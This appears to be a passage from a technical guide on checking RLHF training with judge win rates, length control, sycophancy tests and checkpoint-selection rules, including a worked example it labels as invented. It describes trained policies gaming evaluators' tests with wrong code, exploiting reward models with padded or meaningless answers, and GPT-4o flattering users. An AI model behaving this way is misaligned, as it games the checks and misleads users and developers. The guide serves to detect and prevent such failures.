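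The time limits probably made this worse. Evaluators had three minutes per question, which is too short to carefully read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The benchmark's answer key came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit.

In the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the policy for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. The policy learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were wrong. Running the benchmark's full set of tests, about 34 per problem, exposes the errors without relying on anyone's opinion.

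A win rate can also mislead when the judge assesses quality correctly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an initial policy whose better answers also tended to contain an unwanted trait. The trait appeared in 19% of answers before PPO and almost all answers afterward. The trained policy's win rate against the initial policy, as judged by GPT-4.1, also rose.

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the trait 79% of the time. The new answers won because they were better in other ways, and the win rate doesn't show that the trait came with those improvements. Human comparisons would have missed it too, because people in a separate survey also preferred the answers with the trait. Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the trait to quality, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. A developer can track such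 a trait by counting how often it appears at each checkpoint, but first has to notice it, usually by reading answers.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. Users had found the new version too flattering and agreeable, even when they described harmful plans or mistaken beliefs.

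OpenAI explained the failure the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

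In this case, users' overall preferences favored a model that OpenAI soon judged unfit to keep. OpenAI didn't describe a win rate against the initial policy, so this isn't a documented failure of that check. But a judge model may have the same weakness as users or a worse one, since judges in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose flattering answers far more often than people did.

Length control is unlikely to catch sycophancy, because agreeing with someone takes few words. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were on average about 125 characters shorter than the others. A correction that favors shorter answers could therefore raise a sycophantic policy's score.

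Sycophancy needs a test separate from the win rate. For example, the developer can describe 200 disputes twice, once from each person's point of view, and ask the policy who is right. A policy that takes the speaker's side in both versions is agreeing with whoever is asking. If this happens in 20 disputes with the initial policy and 70 with a later checkpoint, the rate of sycophancy has risen from 10% to 35%.

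### What the added checks cost and miss

The estimates below are for one checkpoint. They use the same illustrative judge prices as before and assume human evaluators earn $30 an hour.

| Check | Approximate cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Second judge from another family, 500 pairs in both orders | $6 | Errors that both judges make |
| 1,000 short questions with known answers | Under $1 for grading, plus generation | Open-ended requests |
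| Stated confidence on the same questions | Almost nothing extra | Confident tone in longer answers |
| Blind human comparison of 200 pairs | $500, at five minutes per pair | Errors that take longer to find |
| Reading 50 answers | Two to three hours of the developer's time | Rare failures |

A second judge is most useful when the two win rates diverge. If the policy's win rate rises from 60% to 75% under one judge but stays at 60% under the other, at least one judge is responding to something other than quality. Agreement is less informative because strong judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found.

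Accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but it can fall for several reasons. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), a small workshop study, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, and the share of responses with a readable final answer fell from 90% to 11%. The policy wrote until it reached the 256-token limit, which usually cut off the line meant to contain the answer, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that its reasoning got worse.

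When the trained model did answer, it was correct 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. The 66% figure is based on only about 35 responses, so it is weak evidence that the model's legal ability survived. Sahoo and Shenk couldn't tell whether the policy had learned to avoid answering or had run out of space. In either case, the test correctly showed that the policy had become useless under that limit. Repeating the test with a higher limit would help find the cause.

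The developer should report accuracy alongside calibration. A policy that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. The test measures confidence only when the prompt asks for a number. The same policy may sound far more certain in ordinary conversation, so the developer should also count hedging phrases in the answers used for the win rate.

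Human comparison costs more when the task is difficult. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, evaluators earned $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute judgment. Judging 250 answers from each of two models once would therefore cost $750 to $1,500 and take 25 hours. Their programming evaluators had ten minutes per program, so the same number of judgments would take about 83 hours. Hiding which model wrote an answer prevents favoritism but doesn't make errors easier to see. Evaluators also need time, access to sources and, for technical answers, enough expertise to check them.

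Reading answers is the only check in the table that can reveal a failure nobody thought to test for. A developer who reads 50 random answers has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing a problem that affects 10% of answers, and a 36% chance of missing one that affects 2%. The developer can improve the odds by also reading pairs on which two judges disagree, or prompts on which the checkpoint has only recently started to win. These selected pairs show what has changed, but the developer needs the random sample to estimate how common the change is.

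## Reading the curves and choosing a checkpoint

The win rate is most useful when it moves differently from the training reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, where they recorded both throughout training.

### A run in which the check worked

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on preferred answers to produce the SFT model. They trained a reward model that chose the better answer in about 70% of test pairs, and ran PPO for one pass over roughly 33,000 training examples. At ten evenly spaced checkpoints, DeepSeek-V3 compared the policy's answers with the SFT model's on 256 held-out prompts, judging each pair in both orders.

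Under ordinary PPO, the reward kept climbing while the win rate fell. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the final policy beat the SFT model on only 0.37% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, or about three. Its answers had grown from 899 to 2,008 on the benchmark's length measure.

The answers show what had gone wrong. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the policy strung technical words into sentences that meant almost nothing. In a run on another dataset, a user asked whether a trip to the Caribbean or to Las Vegas would cost more. The policy praised the Caribbean's beaches and hotels but didn't compare prices.

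Fu and colleagues also tried several ways of changing the reward. These are some of the results at the end of training:

| Method | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 899 | 50% | 50% | 4.6 |
| Ordinary PPO | 2,008 | 0.37% | 0.10% | 1.9 |
| ODIN | 3,672 | 0% | 0% | 1.4 |
| LSC | 1,556 | 53.8% | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| WARM | 1,073 | 63.2% | 60.7% | 4.7 |
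| Minmax | 1,159 | 70.9% | 67.0% | 4.9 |

ODIN trains separate reward outputs for length and quality but uses only the quality output. WARM averages the weights of five reward models. Minmax rescales each reward using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. LSC compresses high rewards so that further increases count for less.

ODIN's answers were four times as long as the SFT model's but won no comparisons. Length can sway a judge choosing between two reasonable answers, but it didn't help text that had stopped making sense. A judge with a length bias can therefore still detect a collapse. Policies that write longer answers of about the same quality are harder to judge.

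The table shows the last checkpoint of each run. A developer who tracked the win rate during ordinary PPO could have kept a much better one. Fu and colleagues say that their method, PAR, does little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is keeping the win rate high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

### When the correction crosses 50%

LSC appears to beat the SFT model on raw win rate but lose to it on length-controlled win rate, and both rates are close to 50%. With 805 prompts, the raw rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of 50.3% to 57.2%. Using the same standard error for the length-controlled rate gives an interval of 44.1% to 51.0%, but the real interval is probably wider because the length correction adds its own uncertainty.

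The raw result is therefore weak evidence of an improvement, and the corrected result doesn't show that the policy got worse. LSC's MT-Bench score was slightly above the SFT model's, which is some evidence against a decline, although DeepSeek-V3 judged both tests. The safest reading is that the LSC policy was about as good as the SFT model, and its answers were 73% longer.

If the true length-controlled rate is 47.6%, showing that it is below 50% would take about 3,300 prompts, even ignoring the error added by the length correction. A developer would learn more by asking people whether the added text helps.

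### What different combinations suggest

No single curve is enough to diagnose a run. The table lists common combinations, assuming that the reference is the initial policy.

| Reward | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Length | KL divergence | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Steady | Up slowly | The answers are improving | Read a small sample and continue |
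| Up | Up | Flat or down | Up | Up | The judge overrates length, or the added text is useful | Ask people to compare answers that differ mainly in the added text |
| Up | Flat or down | Up | Down | Up | The judge underrates short answers, or the correction is too generous to them | Test accuracy and look for missing content |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Steady | Up | The reward model favors something the judge doesn't, or the reference is too weak | Read recent answers; add a stronger reference if the win rate is above 85% |
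| Up | Sudden jump | Sudden jump | Any | Up | The policy has made a real advance or found a trick that fools both models | Read the answers and use a second judge |
| Up | Down | Down | Any | Up | Over-optimization, or too many unfinished answers | Check the token limit, then read the answers |
| Down | Down | Down | Any | Sharp rise | Training has become unstable | Check the optimizer's logs and return to an earlier checkpoint |
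| Flat | Near 50% | Near 50% | Steady | Near zero | The policy has barely changed | Try a weaker KL penalty or a higher learning rate |

Fu and colleagues saw several of these patterns when they trained four models on a second dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With Gemma2-9B, ordinary PPO first raised the reward without improving the answers. After about 2,600 training examples, the reward collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. With Qwen3-4B under GRPO, the reward and win rate rose together, and the win rate finished at about 84%.

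Llama 3.1 8B declined more gradually under GRPO, with its win rate falling from about 68% to 52% as its reward rose. The final policy still narrowly beat the SFT model, so a developer who checked only whether the win rate was above 50% would have missed the decline. A developer therefore needs to compare each checkpoint with the best earlier one as well as with the reference.

Detecting a gradual decline depends more on the judge's accuracy than detecting a collapse does. Two of the paper's authors labeled 200 pairs from a PAR run. GPT-5-nano agreed with each of them about 75% of the time, and they agreed with each other 78% of the time. Their win rates for the policy, 70.0% and 71.5%, were close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. But PAR had kept this run from declining, and the sample combined all its checkpoints, so the test provides little evidence about how well the judge tracks a policy that is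 getting worse.

The developer can also put the reward on the same scale as the win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model's scores predict a win rate of

$$W_{\text{predicted}} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i)-r(x_i,y_i^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where y_i is the policy's answer to prompt x_i and y_i^ref is the reference's. A reward 1 point higher on every prompt predicts a win rate of 73%. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, these predictions followed the judge's win rate up to about 80% and became unreliable above that. The threshold may differ for another reward model, but a growing gap is easier to notice on a shared scale than on two unrelated ones.

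### A worked example

In this invented run, a judge compares each checkpoint with the initial policy on the same 800 prompts. Fewer than 1% of answers reach the token limit. For simplicity, we calculate the predicted win rate as if the reward rose by the same amount on every prompt.

| Step | Average length, in tokens | Gain in reward | Predicted win rate | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
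|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 235 | 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| 400 | 300 | 0.9 | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| 600 | 390 | 1.2 | 77% | 63% | 53% |
| 800 | 480 | 1.4 | 80% | 58% | 47% |

Suppose any two trained checkpoints have different outcomes on 20% of the prompts. The difference between their raw win rates then has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The controlled rates are less precise, so their differences have a standard error of perhaps 2 points, or more for the longest answers.

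Step 800 is the easiest checkpoint to reject. Its reward is the highest, but its raw win rate is 5 points below the peak and its controlled rate is 9 points below. It may be no worse than the initial policy, since chance could explain the difference between 47% and 50%, but the developer has better checkpoints.

Step 600 has the highest raw win rate, but its lead over step 400 is only 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 5. Its answers are also 30% longer. Step 600 may be slightly better than step 400 if the extra text is useful, but it is probably worse if the text is padding, so the developer has little reason to choose it in either case.

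Human raters should compare answers from steps 200 and 400. Step 400's raw win rate is clearly higher, by 4 points, but the difference disappears after length correction. The raters should judge whether the additional 65 tokens make step 400's answers better. A blind comparison of 200 pairs of answers to new prompts costs $500 at the same rates as before.

The developer should decide in advance what result would justify step 400's longer answers. If the developer requires a statistically significant preference, people must choose step 400 in at least 114 of the 200 pairs, leaving out ties. If they choose it less often, the developer keeps step 200, which gives shorter answers and has had less time to exploit the reward model.

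This rule favors the earlier checkpoint. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raw win rates of 61% and 57% imply that step 400 would win about 54% of direct comparisons. If people shared that preference, step 400 would pass the test less than a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a preference this small would take about 1,200 pairs and cost $3,000. The developer has to decide whether such a small improvement is worth that cost, especially if every user will get longer answers to read.

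### Rules to set before the run

A developer who chooses the stopping rule after seeing the curves can find a reason to prefer almost any checkpoint. *InfoMem*, a 2026 paper on training models to handle long documents, set a simple rule before comparing methods and applied it to all of them. The rule was to select the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, or the earlier one if two were tied.

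Stopping rules are harder because a real decline can look like random variation. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a computing cluster running many RLHF jobs at once. Quality peaked and then fell in 60% of the runs and kept improving in the rest. Their rule stopped a run after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score and kept its best checkpoint.

| Rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
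|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in the evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss stops improving | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every run halfway | 100% | 64.5% |

Stopping after a single fall ended more runs, while requiring four consecutive falls ended almost none. The rule saved 24% of the planned computing time when the simulated cluster evaluated runs after every 5% of training, but less than 1% when it evaluated them after every 30%.

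These figures are probably too optimistic for a real win-rate check because Zhang and colleagues designed the healthy runs to keep rising. If a run's true win rate is flat and each of ten measurements has independent random error, any three consecutive measurements have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and the chance that this happens at least once in the run is 77%. Two consecutive falls, counted regardless of size, are therefore poor evidence of over-optimization.

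*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a practical handbook, recommends stopping if the win rate stalls for at least 200 steps while the reward rises. In the worked example, consecutive measurements are 200 steps apart, so chance could easily trigger that rule too.

A more cautious set of rules takes the size of each fall into account:

- Continue training as long as neither the raw nor the controlled win rate is more than two standard errors below its best earlier value. The standard error here is that of the difference between the two checkpoints.
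- After one such fall, judge the stored answers from nearby steps and read a random sample. Training can continue in the meantime.
- Stop after two such falls in a row, or after one fall of more than three standard errors.
- Stop if neither win rate reaches a new high in five evaluations, even if neither has clearly fallen.
- Roll back to the earliest checkpoint whose controlled win rate is within one standard error of the highest. Choose a later one only if people prefer its answers.
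- Reject any checkpoint that fails the accuracy, refusal or sycophancy tests, whatever its win rate.

In the worked example, the run continues through step 600, where the controlled rate is only 1.5 standard errors below its peak. At step 800 the raw rate is 3.1 standard errors below its peak, and the controlled rate is lower still, so training stops. The rollback rule selects step 200, and the human comparison determines whether step 400 replaces it.

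These thresholds are a starting point, and the right ones depend on the consequences of each mistake. If the developer saves the weights regularly, training past the peak wastes computing time but doesn't lose the best checkpoint. Stopping too early may miss a later improvement. A developer training a small model can wait for stronger evidence before stopping than one whose run occupies thousands of processors.

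The developer can use other measurements to decide when to look more closely. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compare the reward model's internal representations of the policy's answers with those of the SFT model's answers. They flag an answer if they would expect fewer than 1% of SFT answers to be as unusual. If the flagged share rises to 20%, many of the policy's answers are unlike the SFT model's. The researchers found that answers exploiting the reward model consistently appeared as outliers, but an answer can also be an outlier because it is much better than anything the SFT model wrote. Their method requires a specially trained reward model.

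A limit on KL divergence has a similar weakness. Choi and colleagues stopped training each larger model once it had moved as far from the initial policy as the smallest model had after 500 steps. This is a fair way to compare runs at equal distance, but it doesn't show where quality peaks. The developer can use the limit to trigger an extra evaluation instead of an automatic stop.

Rolling back doesn't fix the cause of the decline, so the policy will probably deteriorate again if the developer resumes from step 200 with the same reward model and settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends doubling the KL coefficient and adding examples of the unwanted behavior to the reward model's training data as bad answers.

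### Choosing by reward or at a plateau

Many developers choose the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, did this every 200 steps as a precaution against over-optimization. But if the reward rises throughout a run, this rule always chooses the last checkpoint. The rules give different answers in the worked example:

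| Selection rule | Step chosen | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 800 | 58% | 47% |
| Highest reward | 800 | 58% | 47% |
| Highest raw win rate | 600 | 63% | 53% |
| Highest controlled win rate, with ties going to the earlier step | 200 | 57% | 56% |

Reward can be a useful guide before over-optimization begins. Huo and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with five versions that left doubtful rewards out of training, each at a different level of strictness. Across these six settings, as the average reward increased from 2.10 to 2.45, the win rate rose from 57.4% to 63.5%. The setting with the highest reward, 2.56, had a win rate of 62.9%, but this drop is too small to mean much, so selecting by reward in this range would have worked about as well as selecting by win rate.

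Fu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The reward fell, but the win rate improved. A developer who chose the coefficient by reward would have picked the setting with the lower win rate. Developers can't tell from the reward alone which of these patterns a run is following.

A held-out score can mislead even when it measures accuracy. *RecurSE* (2026) describes a method for training language models to act as judges. For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best checkpoints were around steps 130 to 140, but selecting by validation accuracy alone led to step 180. That checkpoint scored 5.41 points lower than the best available one on tests from outside the training data. The paper's own selection rule did better by also checking whether the model had become worse at ranking answers.

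Fu and colleagues also suggest stopping training with their own method, PAR, when the PAR reward levels off. This would reduce the need for repeated evaluation. PAR replaces the reward with the reward model's predicted probability that the policy's answer beats the reference's, σ(r − r_ref). This probability can't exceed 1, so it flattens as r rises. Raising r − r_ref from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the PAR reward, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

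In the main experiment, PAR had a length-controlled win rate of 70.8% after one pass through the data. Its win rate stayed high during a second pass, while those of Minmax and WARM declined. PAR's win rate changed little around its plateau, so stopping near it was safe.

The plateau alone doesn't show that quality has peaked, since the PAR reward would flatten even if the answers were getting worse. PAR also didn't prevent a decline when Fu and colleagues used it with GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate fell late in training and ended at about 62%, while the reward kept rising. The rule has even less support under ordinary PPO, because in the main experiment the reward was still climbing as the win rate collapsed. A developer who uses PAR can save money by measuring the win rate less often early on, but should still measure it before, during and after the plateau.

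Choosing a checkpoint by win rate doesn't guarantee a better model than keeping the last one. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on math problems with reinforcement learning and compared selection rules on four tests. Among the three usual rules, choosing by training reward gave the best result in five of the twelve combinations of model and test, keeping the last checkpoint in three, and choosing by validation reward in two, with ties in the other two. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

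*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) found something similar in 60 SFT runs on math. Choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat choosing by validation loss by 0.71 points, but it beat using the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35.

Neither study used a learned reward model that a policy could exploit, and such exploitation is the main reason to choose an earlier RLHF checkpoint. But they do show that a selection rule can beat a poor alternative without beating the simplest one, which is to take the last checkpoint. The developer should therefore include the last checkpoint in the final comparison on new prompts. If the selected checkpoint isn't clearly better there, the run probably hadn't passed its peak, and training longer may be more useful than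 searching the saved checkpoints for a better one.
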